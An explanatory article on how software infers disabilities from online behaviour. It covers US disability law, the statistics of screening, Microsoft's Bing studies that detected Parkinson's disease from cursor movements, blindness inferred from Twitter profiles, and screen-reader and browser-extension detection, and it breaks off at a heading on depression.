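# Disability inferred from online behaviour, and discrimination by software in hiring, schools, public safety and healthcare

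## What it means to infer a disability, and how harm can follow

Disability inference means concluding from other data that a person has a disability they have not disclosed to whoever draws the conclusion. The data can be ordinary, such as the movement of a cursor, the wording of posts, the font size a reader chooses, or an eight-month gap on a résumé. People have always inferred disabilities from signs such as a limp or a long pause, but software can do it for millions of people at once, often without their knowledge, using records that nobody made with health in mind. Software can also penalise a disabled person without inferring a disability, by scoring something that person ordinarily does as a fault.

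Meredith Ringel Morris, a computer scientist then at Microsoft Research, warned in *AI and Accessibility* (2020), a column first circulated as a preprint in 2019, that algorithms could infer disability from ordinary computer use and treat people differently because of it. Her own team had inferred from Twitter profiles and activity whether users were blind, and other researchers had assessed from mouse movements on a search engine's homepage whether people had Parkinson's disease. Morris wrote that health insurers might use such inferences to deny people coverage, or employers might target job advertisements so that disabled people never see them. The column cites no case of either happening.

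### What counts as a disability

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Disability* sets out two accounts of disability that philosophers and sociologists have long debated. On the medical account, a disabled person's limitations come from the state of their body or mind. On the social account, they come from exclusion, whether deliberate or caused by buildings and routines designed without disabled people in mind. The Union of the Physically Impaired against Segregation, a British group, gave the social account its best-known form in 1976, when it declared that "it is society which disables physically impaired people". The group used "impairment" for a trait of the person and "disability" for the disadvantage that society adds. Critics object that this understates the disadvantage an impairment can bring by itself. Defenders reply that the group never denied such disadvantage and only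 reserved the word "disability" for exclusion.

The United Nations convention on disability rights describes disabled people as having long-term impairments which, in interaction with various barriers, may hinder their full participation in society. *Ableism And Disability Discrimination in New Surveillance Technologies* (Brown, Shetty and colleagues, 2022), a report for the Center for Democracy & Technology, a Washington advocacy organisation, quotes this definition. A classifier trained on tremor in cursor data can detect, at best, an impairment. Whether the result disables anyone depends on how the classifier's owner uses it. A rule that turns people away for a tremor is a barrier in the convention's sense.

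The Americans with Disabilities Act (ADA), the main US law against disability discrimination, covers a person on any of three grounds, which appear in govinfo's *The Public Health and Welfare*, the official text of title 42 of the US Code. The grounds are a physical or mental impairment that substantially limits a major life activity (such as seeing, concentrating, communicating or working), a record of such an impairment, and "being regarded as having such an impairment". Since Congress broadened the definition in 2008, a condition that comes and goes counts if it would be substantially limiting when active. Courts must also disregard the help a person gets from medication or from assistive technology, such as screen readers, captions and eye trackers. Depression in remission and epilepsy controlled by drugs can therefore qualify, even though colleagues might never notice them.

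The "regarded as" ground matters most when an inference is wrong. If an employer's software marks a healthy applicant as likely to have Parkinson's disease and the employer rejects her for that reason, she has no impairment and no record of one. The act still covers her if she can show that the employer acted because of an "actual or perceived" impairment, whether or not anyone believed that it limited her. This ground excludes impairments that are both minor and transitory, meaning expected to last six months or less. According to the federal commentary in Corada's *Sections 35.108(f) and 36.105(f)*, Congress included the ground to protect people from decisions based on mistaken beliefs, fears, myths or prejudices. The ADA National Network's *What does "regarded as" having a disability mean?* also lists people who have no impairment but whom an organisation treats as having one.

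Discrimination based on perceived disability is hard to prove, because the applicant has to learn that the software guessed they had a disability and then link that guess to the decision. This legal ground also fits badly when nobody perceived an impairment, as when exam software flags a student's involuntary eye movements as cheating.

### Disclosure and stigma

Disclosure is a person's decision to tell others about their disability, and they usually choose whom to tell and why. For example, a student may tell only the exam office, in order to get extra time, which is an accommodation (a change to a task, test or workplace that lets a disabled person take part on equal terms). Inferring a disability from someone's online behaviour takes that choice away from them.

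In *Stigma* (1963), the sociologist Erving Goffman explained why the choice to disclose matters. He defined a stigma as an attribute that is "deeply discrediting", but added that it is really a relation between an attribute and a stereotype. People who learn of the attribute think less of the person and discriminate, often without thinking, in ways that reduce the person's chances in life. They also tend to assume the person has other failings; some people, he noted, shout at the blind as if they were deaf. Goffman called a person "discredited" when others already know of the difference or can see it, and "discreditable" when they neither know of it nor can see it. Discredited people have to deal with others' reactions, while discreditable people have to decide whom to tell, when, and how much.

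People with early Parkinson's disease or depression are often "discreditable", meaning they have a condition that could bring stigma if others knew about it. A correct inference reveals the condition without their consent, sometimes before a doctor has diagnosed it. A false inference can discredit someone who doesn't have the condition.

People have good reason to be careful about disclosing a disability. *Considerations for AI Fairness for People with Disabilities* (Trewin, Basson and colleagues, 2019) cites a field study in which cover letters that disclosed a spinal cord injury or Asperger's syndrome drew 26% fewer positive responses from employers, although neither condition was likely to affect productivity in the job. Discrimination or prejudice against disabled people is called ableism. Removing names from a dataset gives little protection against it, because disabled people are often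 easy to re-identify. If only one person in a neighbourhood uses a wheelchair or receives deliveries of colostomy bags, the records identify that person without a name. Morris notes that for people with rare disabilities, the standard technique of making each record look like several others can fail because there are too few similar people.

### From behaviour to a score

Most disability inference is a form of classification, which Solon Barocas, Moritz Hardt and Arvind Narayanan describe in *Classification*, a chapter of their textbook on fairness and machine learning. The system predicts Y, which is 1 if a person has the condition and 0 if not, from observed features, X. For a website visitor, these might include font size, the use of captions, and how long the cursor hovers before a click. The developer starts with a set of people for whom both X and Y are known, and each person's Y is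 their label. A learning algorithm uses these examples to build a function that converts features into a score. The ideal score is the probability of the condition given the features, r(x) = P(Y = 1 | X = x). Someone then chooses a threshold t, and the system flags everyone whose score is above it.

People make choices at each step. A label may be a doctor's diagnosis or something weaker, such as a person's own remark in a post, and the algorithm will reproduce whatever the labels record. Setting the threshold means judging how bad a false alarm is compared with a missed case. A threshold of one half minimises total errors, but it is the right choice only if the two are equally bad, and the person who sets it is seldom the one harmed by a false alarm.

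Two numbers describe a test's errors at a given threshold. Sensitivity is the share of people with the condition whom the test flags, and specificity is the share of people without it whom the test does not flag. *Foundational Statistical Principles in Medical Research* (Monaghan, Rahman and colleagues, 2021) shows the trade-off between them in data on 2,162 men who had biopsies for prostate cancer. At a threshold of 0.08 on a blood measure adjusted for prostate size, sensitivity was 98% and specificity 16%. At 0.15, sensitivity fell to 72% and specificity rose to 57%. Researchers often summarise all possible thresholds with the area under the curve (AUC), which is the probability that a randomly chosen person with the condition scores higher than a randomly chosen person without it. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 is perfect.

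None of these figures gives the chance that a flagged person actually has the condition. That is the positive predictive value (PPV), and it depends on how common the condition is. Let s be sensitivity, c specificity and p the share of people with the condition. Then a share s·p of the whole population has the condition and gets a flag, while a share (1−c)(1−p) gets a flag without having it, so

PPV = s·p / (s·p + (1−c)(1−p))

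A test with 90% sensitivity and 90% specificity, run on 10,000 people of whom 1% have the condition, flags 90 of the 100 who have it and 990 of the 9,900 who do not. The PPV, the share of flagged people who have the condition, is 90/1,080, or about 8%. If 20% of the people had the condition, the PPV would be 69%. In the prostate data, 499 of the 2,162 men had significant cancer, and the PPV at the lower cutoff was 26%. If only 10 of them had it, the formula gives a PPV of about 0.5%.

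This is why a classifier can do well on a research sample rich in patients and still be wrong about most of the people it flags in the general public. Monaghan and colleagues treat sensitivity and specificity as broadly stable features of a test, but they may be less stable for behavioural data. A slow cursor can come from age, arthritis or a bad mouse, so a specificity measured on one group of volunteers may not hold for another. A classifier with a low PPV can still do harm. In the example above, a flag raises the probability of the condition from 1% to 8%, which could be useful to an insurer or advertiser who loses little by excluding healthy people.

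### Three routes to harm

Harm can follow most directly from a tool built to detect a condition. Trewin and colleagues call attempts to infer disability status "an ethical minefield" and use stuttering as an example. Detecting a stutter in order to send a recording to a speech recogniser that handles it better may be acceptable, but using the same detector to evaluate a job applicant could be discriminatory and possibly illegal. Because the same code can serve both uses, they want any such inference to be visible to the user, optional and open to challenge. Brown and colleagues describe how Facebook scanned nearly everyone's posts for signs of suicidal intent and passed what it found to emergency responders, without users' affirmative consent. The aim was to protect people, but they write that users in crisis begged friends not to report their posts because Facebook tended to deactivate or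 restrict flagged accounts.

Software can harm disabled people without trying to detect disability if it relies on a proxy, a recorded fact that goes with disability and can stand in for it in a decision. Examples include a gap in employment, the school a person attended, and the time they took to fill in an online form. Suppose a company trains a hiring model on its present staff, few of whom ever took a year off. The model gives lower scores to applicants with employment gaps, including those who were ill for a year, even though no one at the company asked about illness or wished to know. The applicants who sued Workday, a seller of hiring software, allege discrimination by proxy.

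Harm can also come from misreading, where software scores a disabled person's ordinary behaviour as a fault without detecting the disability. Many of the clearest examples come from a workshop in October 2018, where 40 disability advocates, disabled people, researchers and practitioners discussed what could go wrong. Trewin and colleagues report that participants worried security software might mistake a deaf signer's strong facial expressions for anger, or the gait of someone with a prosthetic leg for that of someone hiding a weapon. A diagnostic tool that treats pauses in speech as a sign of Alzheimer's disease might misdiagnose someone whose disability affects their speech. These were mostly scenarios the participants foresaw, so they are weaker evidence than recorded incidents.

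The same measurement can be a proxy for disability or be misread, depending on how it is used. Scoring a long response time on a test as ignorance of the material is a misreading, because the applicant may know the answer and be waiting for a screen reader to finish. An employment gap is usually recorded accurately, but it does harm when it stands in for a disability.

### Why deleting the disability field does not help

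Removing any mention of disability from the data does not stop software from inferring it when other features carry the same information. Barocas, Hardt and Narayanan use the example of visits to Pinterest, which had a small correlation with being female in the United States when they wrote. One such correlation is almost useless for classifying an individual, but a browsing history contains a great many. If two equally large groups differ on average by a fifth of a standard deviation on each of many independent, normally distributed features, the best possible guess at a person's group is right 54% of the time with one feature, 84% with 100 and about 98% with 400. Real features overlap, so accuracy rises more slowly in practice. But if a classifier used the deleted field, retraining it on enough of the others will, as *Classification* puts it, yield an "essentially equivalent classifier".

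Deleting disability from the input data helps even less with the other two routes. It changes nothing in a detector, where disability is the output, or in a misreading, where disability was never part of the calculation.

Deleting the disability field can also make matters worse, because an organisation that holds no disability data cannot check whether its tool disadvantages disabled people. Trewin and colleagues therefore favour keeping explicit disability information where possible, so that developers can test for bias and correct it. However, stigma gives disabled people good reason to withhold that information. A single column marked "disabled" would also be too crude. An inaccessible test website does no harm to most wheelchair users but may shut out people who navigate by keyboard alone, and an average over both groups can hide the problem.

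Deleting the disability field has some effect on what a company can be accused of. MIT OpenCourseWare's teaching module *Protected Attributes and "Fairness through Unawareness"* describes disparate treatment as involving the intentional use of variables tied to a protected trait, and disparate impact as arising without that intention. In law, a disparate impact claim concerns the harm that a neutral-looking rule does to a protected group, whether or not anyone intended it. An employer who rejects applicants because a disability detector flagged them is exposed to a claim of disparate treatment. So is one who filters out applicants with employment gaps in order to avoid hiring people who have been ill. If the employer adopted the same filter without that aim, or bought a test that misreads autistic applicants, the claim would ordinarily be disparate impact, and leaving the disability field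 empty would not be a defence.

In the opinion article *When Algorithms Learn to Discriminate*, Kornilov (2025) argues that plaintiffs bringing such claims must identify the specific rule that causes the harm, and asks where that rule is in a neural network with millions of parameters. This objection is strongest if the rule has to be inside the network. A plaintiff may do better to point to the employer's decision to use the tool with a particular cutoff, which is a policy that a person chose and can explain.

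## Parkinson's disease inferred from searches and cursor movements

Parkinson's disease is a progressive brain disorder that causes tremor, stiffness and slow movement. Inference from ordinary browsing is better documented for Parkinson's than for any other condition, and most of the research comes from Microsoft. To improve its search engine, Bing, the company routinely records what people type, what they click and how the cursor moves across the results page. Its researchers used these records to try to identify people who had the disease.

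### Labels taken from search queries

White, Doraiswamy and Horvitz (2018), in *Detecting neurodegenerative disorders from web search signals*, analysed 18 months of logs from 31,321,773 Bing users in the United States. The logs carried no names, so the researchers could not look up medical records and inferred diagnoses from the searches instead. They counted anyone who typed a first-person statement such as "just diagnosed with parkinsons" as having the disease, and left out queries that were evidently about a father or a spouse. This gave them 703 patients, all of whom had also searched for symptoms. The other 31,321,070 users had searched for symptoms without mentioning a diagnosis, and they served as the healthy comparison group.

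For each person, the researchers computed more than 50 features, many of which described cursor speed, changes of direction and scrolling. The researchers defined a tremor as a back-and-forth cursor movement of no more than 20 pixels each way. Other features recorded how often someone repeated a query, clicked the same result again, searched for symptoms, or mentioned a risk factor such as a head injury. Bing's software estimated age and sex. In the finished classifier, the average time between repeated queries and the share of queries that were repeats had the most weight, followed by the number and frequency of tremors. Cursor speed and scrolling each had roughly a quarter of the weight of the top feature.

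When set to wrongly flag 20% of the comparison group, the classifier detected 94.2% of the labelled patients. It detected 83.1% at a false-positive rate of 10%, 42.0% at 1% and 34.6% at 0.1%. The AUC was 0.94 with 18 months of data and 0.82 with six. A preliminary version for Alzheimer's disease had an AUC of 0.91.

The study's main weakness is its labels, which record who typed a sentence stating a diagnosis. White and colleagues describe the classifier as predicting exactly that. At the strictest setting it would flag about 243 of the 703 patients and about 31,300 people in the comparison group, so fewer than one flag in a hundred would match a stated diagnosis. Some of the flagged people in the comparison group must have had the disease, however. According to *Parkinson disease*, an analysis of German health-insurance records, 0.35% of Germany's population had it in 2022. If the same were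 true of the Bing users, about 110,000 of them had the disease, but the labels identified only 703. A newly diagnosed person might well repeat her searches because she is worried, whatever the state of her memory. The researchers acknowledge that they had no definitive evidence of who was ill, and they think the classifier probably recognised existing disease rather than forecasting it.

### A classifier without the search text

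Another team, mostly at Microsoft's laboratory in Israel, addressed part of this problem by choosing a better comparison group. *Detecting Parkinson's Disease from interactions with a search engine* (Allerhand, Youngmann and colleagues, 2018) compared 281 users who had typed phrases such as "I have Parkinson's" with 163 who had typed phrases such as "My husband has Parkinson's". Spouses tend to be similar in age and living circumstances, and both groups had reason to read about the disease, so interest in it could not distinguish them. The researchers used the text of the queries to sort users into groups but kept it out of the classifier, apart from simple measures such as the number of spelling mistakes.

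They used the timing and path of the cursor instead of the text. They defined some features by hand, such as speed and the number of shakes. For the rest, they trained a neural network to predict where and when the cursor would move next, and used its internal state at the end of each search session as a summary of the person's movements. The classifier then scored each session from 0 to 1, and the software marked a user as ill if more than half of their sessions scored above 0.5.

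In *A machine learning algorithm successfully screens for Parkinson's in web users* (2019), Youngmann, Allerhand and colleagues reported an AUC of 0.93 for this method. It detected 84% of the self-described patients at a false-positive rate of 10%, 62% at 5%, and 45% at 1%. Slowness seems to have mattered more than shaking, since two of the three most informative features were the delay before a person's first action on the results page and the average time between successive cursor positions.

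The spouse comparison also has flaws. Husbands and wives usually differ in sex, as Allerhand and colleagues note, so a classifier could score well partly by telling men's cursor habits from women's. With only 163 people in the group, a false-positive rate of 1% amounts to one or two individuals, so any figure calculated from that rate is uncertain too.

Youngmann and colleagues then ran the classifier, at the 1% setting, on people whose risk they expected to differ:

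| Group of Bing users | People | Flagged | Share flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Over 40, with no other criterion | 1,490,987 | 17,843 | 1.2% |
| Over 40, had mentioned a sibling with the disease or an early sign such as loss of smell | 1,064 | 57 | 5.3% |
| Had repeatedly searched for Parkinson's terms or medicines without saying who was ill | 804 | 518 | 64.4% |

The share flagged rises with the expected risk, which is good evidence that the classifier was detecting something real, but weaker evidence about how accurate it was. In the general group, a 1% false-positive rate would by itself produce about 14,900 flags. Only the remaining 2,900 or so suggest disease, and a slightly higher false-positive rate would account for those too. The 64% flagged in the last row is higher than expected, because a test that catches 45% of patients should flag at most about 45% of any group, even if everyone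 in it is ill. The people in that group may have had more advanced disease than those in the training data, or the classifier may have been responding to something else they shared, such as slow and careful reading of medical pages.

In the follow-up, the researchers checked whether even people's best sessions looked more like Parkinson's over time. For each person, they took the tenth of sessions that looked least like Parkinson's and fitted a line through the scores. Scores rose faster among flagged people than among the others, and at about the same rate as among the self-described patients, which fits a progressive disease. However, the scores came from the same classifier that had flagged people, so the follow-up is not an independent check, and no doctor examined anyone. The researchers write that a true test would need medical records or physical examinations, which they ruled out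 for ethical reasons because the data were anonymous.

### Other causes of a shaking cursor

Cursor tremor is the signal most easily mistaken for a diagnosis. White and Horvitz (2019) studied it separately in *Population-scale hand tremor analysis via anonymized mouse cursor signals*, using data from more than 19 million Bing users over 17 days in the autumn of 2017. The log recorded the cursor's position every 10 pixels. They counted a tremor whenever the cursor moved in one direction and immediately back, by no more than 15 pixels each way, at a rate of 1 to 15 cycles per second. People seldom make such small reversals on purpose.

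About 2.7 million users, or 14% of the sample, produced at least one cursor tremor with two or more oscillations. That is many times the share of people who have Parkinson's, so most of these tremors must have had another cause. These users searched for terms such as "shaky hands" about twice as often as expected by chance, but only 565 of them searched for such terms at all.

In a separate experiment, White and Horvitz tested the method on people who could say whether they had a tremor. They paid 1,000 online workers 50 cents each to click on 25 squares and answer a short survey. The software found cursor tremors in 49 of the 67 people who reported shaky hands (73%) and in 32 of the other 933 (3.4%). It detected tremor quite well, but it would have been nearly useless for detecting Parkinson's in this group, because only two participants reported having the disease, while 26 reported essential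 tremor, a more common condition. At least 79 of the 81 people the software picked out did not report having Parkinson's.

Hands also shake from fatigue, fear, exertion and alcohol withdrawal. White and Horvitz add that searching for alarming illnesses can itself cause anxiety, and that a computer vibrates on a train or an aeroplane. Tremor frequency helps a little in distinguishing Parkinson's from essential tremor, but the ranges overlap: clinical studies put Parkinson's tremor at 3 to 7 cycles per second and essential tremor at 4 to 12. The earlier study by White and colleagues separated the two conditions more successfully. Using every feature, their classifier distinguished 309 people who reported Parkinson's from 307 who reported essential tremor with an AUC of 0.92, and it lost the most accuracy when they removed the movement data. These labels again came from searches, and doctors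 often confuse the two conditions. White and Horvitz concluded that logs alone are unlikely to discriminate well enough for a diagnosis.

The equipment is another source of doubt, because the Bing logs do not show whether someone was moving a mouse with the whole hand or a trackpad with one finger. Computers also move the cursor farther for the same hand movement when the hand moves faster, so the distance on the screen does not reliably show the size of a tremor.

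### Tests that people choose to take

Giving everyone the same task removes some of this uncertainty. A search log does not show where a user meant to move the cursor, but when someone traces a line on the screen, the correct path is known and any departure from it can be measured. In *Parkinson Disease Recognition Using a Gamified Website* (2023), Parab, Boster and Washington asked 31 volunteers to trace a straight line, a wave and a spiral, and to press keys when prompted. The volunteers were recruited through the Hawaii Parkinson Association and knew the purpose of the test, and 13 of them said they had the disease. The researchers' model classified 74% of people correctly on average, but calling everyone healthy would have been right 58% of the time. The participants with Parkinson's were also six and a half years older on average than the rest.

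Where neurologists are scarce, few people have a confirmed diagnosis that a model can learn from. The same group addressed this problem in a larger study, *Remote Assessment of Parkinson Disease Using Deep Learning on Structured Mouse-Trace Data* (Washington and colleagues, 2026). Of its 261 volunteers, 73 reported Parkinson's, 33 suspected they had it, and 155 reported neither. The best model trained on the people who only suspected the disease detected 60% of those who reported a diagnosis and correctly identified 97% of the healthy volunteers as not having it. When the researchers trained and tested on reported diagnoses, the figures were 84% and 96%.

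Age may explain part of this success. Nearly two thirds of the healthy volunteers were in their fifties, while most of those with diagnosed or suspected Parkinson's were in their sixties, so a model could do well by detecting signs of age. The researchers did not record who had recently taken medication, which can suppress a tremor. They call the work a feasibility study and say it does not show that the method is useful in clinical screening.

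The type of computer a volunteer uses can also mislead a model. In *Quantifying device type and handedness biases in a remote Parkinson's disease AI-powered assessment*, Tumpa, Zawad and colleagues (2025) found that their models flagged Windows users at 0.38 to 0.70 times the rate of Mac users, with a similar gap between left-handed and right-handed people. Much of the gap between Mac and Windows users probably reflects who signed up. In the 2026 data, from the same group's recruiting in Hawaii, 35 of the 42 Mac users had diagnosed or suspected Parkinson's, compared with 63 of the 208 Windows users. A model trained on such data can learn to use the type of computer as evidence of Parkinson's. In the 2025 study, the best model wrongly flagged about 18% of healthy Mac users and 8% of healthy Windows users, although the first figure is very rough because so few healthy Mac users took part.

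The strongest evidence for tests of this kind comes from one that uses a webcam. In *Validation of remote multimodal AI screening for Parkinson disease across diverse settings*, researchers had 1,865 people, 670 of them with Parkinson's, copy a smile, tap their fingers and read a sentence aloud. The software detected 83% to 87% of the people with Parkinson's and correctly cleared 71% to 78% of the others. A test that wrongly flags more than a fifth of healthy people would be a poor way to screen the general public. However, people who choose to take it often have a reason to suspect a problem, so a larger share of the flags among them are correct.

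Consent also makes these tests fundamentally different from the Bing studies. Participants told the researchers their diagnosis before any software scored them, and a person has to trace a spiral deliberately. Once a passive classifier exists, its owner can run it on anyone whose cursor the site records, without that person's cooperation.

### A million users, older and younger

If a search engine screened a million users aged 65 and over with the 45% sensitivity and 99% specificity reported by Youngmann and colleagues, 14,200 of them would have Parkinson's at the 1.42% prevalence in the German insurance data. The classifier would flag 6,390 of these people and miss the other 7,810. It would also flag 1% of the 985,800 healthy users, or 9,858 people. By the earlier formula for positive predictive value, 39% of the 16,248 flagged users would have the disease.

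The same calculation for a million people gives quite different results in younger populations. In the German data, the rate is 0.61% among people aged 40 and over, and onset before about 40 is very rare. The last row uses an assumed rate of one case in 10,000, chosen for illustration.

| Users | Share with Parkinson's | Ill and flagged | Healthy and flagged | Flags that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
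| 65 and over | 1.42% | 6,390 | 9,858 | 39% |
| 40 and over | 0.61% | 2,745 | 9,939 | 22% |
| Under 40 | 0.01% (assumed) | 45 | 9,999 | 0.4% |

The number of healthy people flagged hardly changes from row to row, while the number of patients found falls almost to zero. A search engine that ran the classifier on everyone would therefore send warnings to about 10,000 healthy people under 40 for every 45 patients it found.

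These figures depend heavily on the assumed specificity. If the classifier wrongly flagged 2% of healthy people over 65, because many of them are slow with a mouse for other reasons, the share of correct flags in that group would fall from 39% to 24%. At the strictest setting White and colleagues reported, with a sensitivity of 34.6% and a false-positive rate of 0.1%, 83% of flags would be correct among the over-65s and about 3% among the under-40s. That setting comes from a classifier that also used people's search queries, and its error rate depends on the doubtful labels described above.

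### Whether to tell the user

Eric Horvitz, a co-author of two of the Bing studies who trained as a doctor, has argued for warning people. Stanford Magazine's *Your Computer May Know You Have Parkinson's. Shall It Tell You?* (2018) traces his interest to a childhood friend who mentioned that he was itching all over. Horvitz asked about yellow eyes and abdominal pain, and urged him to see a doctor at once. The friend had pancreatic cancer and died within a year. Horvitz believes people search for symptoms they keep from their doctors, and that software could detect the pattern in time to help.

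Even researchers who worked on Bing data disagree about how much an early diagnosis of Parkinson's helps. White and colleagues wrote that earlier treatment can slow neurodegenerative disorders. A year later, Youngmann and colleagues wrote that early diagnosis would not currently change the course of Parkinson's, but that it can explain years of constipation, insomnia or depression, direct the person to a neurologist, and let them join trials of new treatments and plan their lives. The case for an unrequested warning is much weaker if these are the only benefits.

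*Ethical Challenges and Opportunities Associated With the Ability to Perform Medical Screening* (Yom-Tov and Cherlow, 2020) compares the search engine to a dermatologist in a lift who notices that a stranger's mole looks cancerous. Some medical ethicists hold that the doctor has a duty to speak, especially when the condition needs urgent treatment. Yom-Tov, a Microsoft researcher who worked on the Parkinson's classifier, and Cherlow, of an Israeli rabbinical organisation, add that search-based screening could reach people who have little access to doctors. The comparison fits Parkinson's badly because early treatment can't cure the disease. A search engine that infers Parkinson's from cursor movements also has less direct evidence than a dermatologist who has seen the mole, and it may be wrong about most of the people it warns.

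A false alarm causes distress and can lead to unnecessary medical procedures. Horvitz, discussing the detection of diseases from searches, asked whether researchers yet knew enough to avoid sending "tens of thousands of people running to their doctor". Some people may not want a correct warning either, and Youngmann and colleagues say ethical guidelines should protect a "right not to know". Yom-Tov and Cherlow warn that people who believe a search engine is watching over their health may put off seeing a doctor. Few would get a warning in time, since only about 16% of people search for their symptoms before a diagnosis.

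Bing's terms of use allow the company to use search data for research, and on that basis White and Horvitz describe the people in their tremor study as consenting users. Yom-Tov and Cherlow found that 0.05% of about 116 million users opened the terms during one month. They doubt that the terms provide informed consent in the medical sense, and consider five ways of telling users what the software has found. An on-screen banner is the most direct, but they would reserve it for emergencies such as a stated intention to commit suicide. The search engine could also rank relevant illnesses higher in its results, show advertisements for a diagnostic questionnaire, ask new users whether they want alerts, or offer a separate service that people join. They think the separate service respects choice best but would attract mostly richer users, and they lean towards advertisements as the best balance.

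Advertisements would make it easier for the inference to leak, because someone who clicks on one aimed at people with suspected Parkinson's tells the advertiser something about their health. A company that can show advertisements to people at risk can also withhold advertisements from them, which is how Morris thought disabled people might miss job openings. Yom-Tov and Cherlow do not discuss insurers or employers, but they say that a search company may be able to identify its users even when its researchers cannot, for instance if the users registered under their real names.

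None of the studies reports that such a score reached an insurer or an employer, so this harm remains hypothetical. If an insurer turned away every older user flagged in the worked example, it would reject 9,858 healthy people along with 6,390 who have the disease. Iakovakis, Hadjidimitriou and colleagues (2018) detected the disease from the timing and pressure of keystrokes. In *Touchscreen typing-pattern analysis*, they concluded that such data count as sensitive personal data even when nobody records the words. They want applications to tell people beforehand what they will record and why.

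Horvitz proposed a detector that people could choose to install on their own computer or phone. It would do all the screening there and could prepare notes for a visit to the doctor. This would deal with part of the danger, because a company that never receives the score cannot sell it or lose it in a breach. The detector would still raise false alarms just as often, but only among people who had asked for it. Not telling users their results protects them much less, because the company can still store those results.

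## Blindness and depression inferred from social media accounts

Researchers have inferred blindness from the way people use public social media accounts, and depression from the words they post. Anyone can view these accounts, including a recruiter or an insurance investigator, whereas the Parkinson's classifiers depend on cursor records that only the owner of a website can collect.

### The profile of a blind Twitter user

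Morris, Zolyomi and colleagues (2016), in *With most of it being pictures now, I rarely use it*, wanted to know how blind people were coping as Twitter filled with images. They surveyed 132 blind users. They also compared six months of tweets and profile data from 116 accounts belonging to blind people with the same data from 116 accounts belonging to sighted people. The two groups differed most in what they did with pictures:

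| | Blind users | Sighted users |
|---|---|---|
| Tweets containing images or other media | 4.78% | 23.43% |
| Users who had replaced the default profile photo | 57.6% | 98.5% |
| Users who had replaced the default header image | 11.4% | 83.3% |

Many blind users did not know that the photo and header existed, or how to change them. The researchers used features like these, along with each account's location setting, in a logistic regression, which gives each feature a weight, adds up the weighted values and converts the sum into a probability. The model classified 90.5% of the accounts correctly, compared with 50% for guessing.

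That figure comes from a sample in which half the people were blind. If one user in 200 were blind, and the model erred equally often on both groups, then among 100,000 users it would flag about 450 of the 500 blind people and about 9,450 sighted people. Fewer than 5% of its flags would be correct. The real share could be even lower, because abandoned and automated accounts often keep the default pictures too.

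The signal also depends on the platform and the year. The share of all tweets with embedded media rose from 15.4% in January 2014 to 28.4% in June 2015, so the contrast the model relied on was changing while the researchers studied it. Facebook (2016) reported that people with visual impairments shared only slightly fewer photos on its site than the average user.

Many blind users were open about their blindness on Twitter. In the survey, 85% said they used it for purposes related to blindness, such as advocacy, and their most popular hashtags included #blind and #a11y, an abbreviation of "accessibility". Someone who posts under #blind to find other blind people may not mean to tell a future employer that she is blind. Users who never mention their blindness can still reveal it by leaving their header image empty.

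A missing profile photo can harm blind people even when nobody infers their blindness from it. Blind Bargains' *Twitter Associates Missing Profile Pics with Spammers* describes a setting that let people mute every account without a profile photo. Among the users in the study, it would have hidden about 42% of the blind people and 1.5% of the sighted ones. Twitter aimed the setting at spam, but the missing photo would have worked as a proxy for blindness.

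### What a screen reader gives away

Apps can often detect directly that a screen reader, a program that reads the contents of a screen aloud, is running. Apple gives developers a function that reports whether VoiceOver, the iPhone's screen reader, is on, as the accessibility specialist Sims told a mailing list in 2018. The National Federation of the Blind's *Access Technology Detection as an App Permission*, a post by Karl Belanger, describes good uses of such functions. For example, the video-call program Zoom sends the screen reader a message when someone joins a meeting.

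The post also describes two companies that used detection to hide features from VoiceOver users. When Amazon added its Alexa assistant to its mobile app, it hid the Alexa button from these users without telling them, and restored it after complaints. In May 2020, Facebook released a tool for designing a cartoon portrait of oneself and hid it in the same way. Both companies may have meant to spare blind people an inaccessible feature, but neither let users decide for themselves whether to use it.

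Web browsers have no equivalent function, so a website has to guess whether a visitor is using a screen reader. In *Screen reader detection heuristics* (MarcoZ, 2014), a discussion among Firefox's developers, one developer reported that a demonstration page had recognised him as a screen-reader user as soon as he pressed a button. When a screen reader activates a button, Firefox simulates a mouse click, which produces a different sequence of events from the one a keyboard user would normally produce. The developers decided to disguise this sequence and to work on an official detection method, hoping that sites would stop relying on tricks if they could ask openly and users could refuse.

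Other signs of assistive technology are harder to remove. Sahib (2021), in *Privacy considerations for detectability of assistive technology using CSS*, warned the World Wide Web Consortium (W3C), which sets web standards, that ordinary styling and accessibility features could indirectly reveal that a visitor uses assistive technology. For instance, a page can include a link that only screen readers present, and a script can record who follows it. W3C's *Web Platform Design Principles* (2023) now advises against features that let sites detect assistive technology, because people who use it may then feel unsafe visiting unfamiliar pages.

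The privacy researcher Olejnik, in *Designing accessible web with privacy*, examined a proposed browser feature that would have sent websites special events, such as an "accessible click", from assistive devices. A browser could ask permission, but users might not realise that agreeing would reveal a disability to the site, which could then store or share that information. A browser could instead translate the special events into ordinary ones. Olejnik doubted that this would always be possible, or that it would hide a person's distinctive way of moving through a page.

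Screen-reader users seem less worried than the specialists. Roselli (2014), in *On Screen Reader Detection*, reports a survey in which 86.5% of respondents were very or somewhat comfortable with detection if it made sites more accessible. MarcoZ objected that the question left out privacy, so many respondents had not given an informed answer. The question was also premised on better access, which detection did not bring to Amazon's VoiceOver users.

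Refusing to be tracked is also harder with a screen reader. *A Large-Scale Evaluation of Cookie Notice Privacy and Accessibility* (Clarke and Mehrnezhad, 2026) used an automated browser and a real screen reader to test 1,058 cookie notices, the pop-ups that ask permission to track a visitor. The screen reader announced only 39% of them as soon as the page loaded, and only 42% had descriptive labels on their buttons. Accepting a notice increased tracking activity fivefold on average. The paper also cites earlier research in which screen-reader users triggered advertising trackers just by moving through a page to learn its layout.

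The extensions that people add to their browsers can also hint at a disability. In April 2026 Fairlinked, an association of commercial LinkedIn users, published an investigation of code on LinkedIn's site. The Next Web's *LinkedIn is secretly scanning your browser for 6,000 extensions* (2026) explains that the code tests Chrome-based browsers for each extension on a list by requesting a file that the extension would contain. The technology news site BleepingComputer confirmed the scanning in its own tests. According to Fairlinked, the list includes tools associated with neurodivergent conditions.

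LinkedIn replied that it looks for extensions that copy members' data without consent, and that it does not use the results to infer sensitive information. Fairlinked has ties to a company whose extension LinkedIn had restricted, so it is also an interested party. In SecurityWeek's *BrowserGate*, the security researcher Tyler Reguly, who tested a tenth of the listed extensions, estimated that LinkedIn could detect only about 2,000 of them and saw no sign of malicious intent. Neither article offers evidence that LinkedIn used the results to identify disabled members. *LinkedIn Faces Class-Action Lawsuits Over Alleged Browser Extension Scanning* (Roche, 2026) reports two class actions over the practice.

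### Depression in Facebook posts

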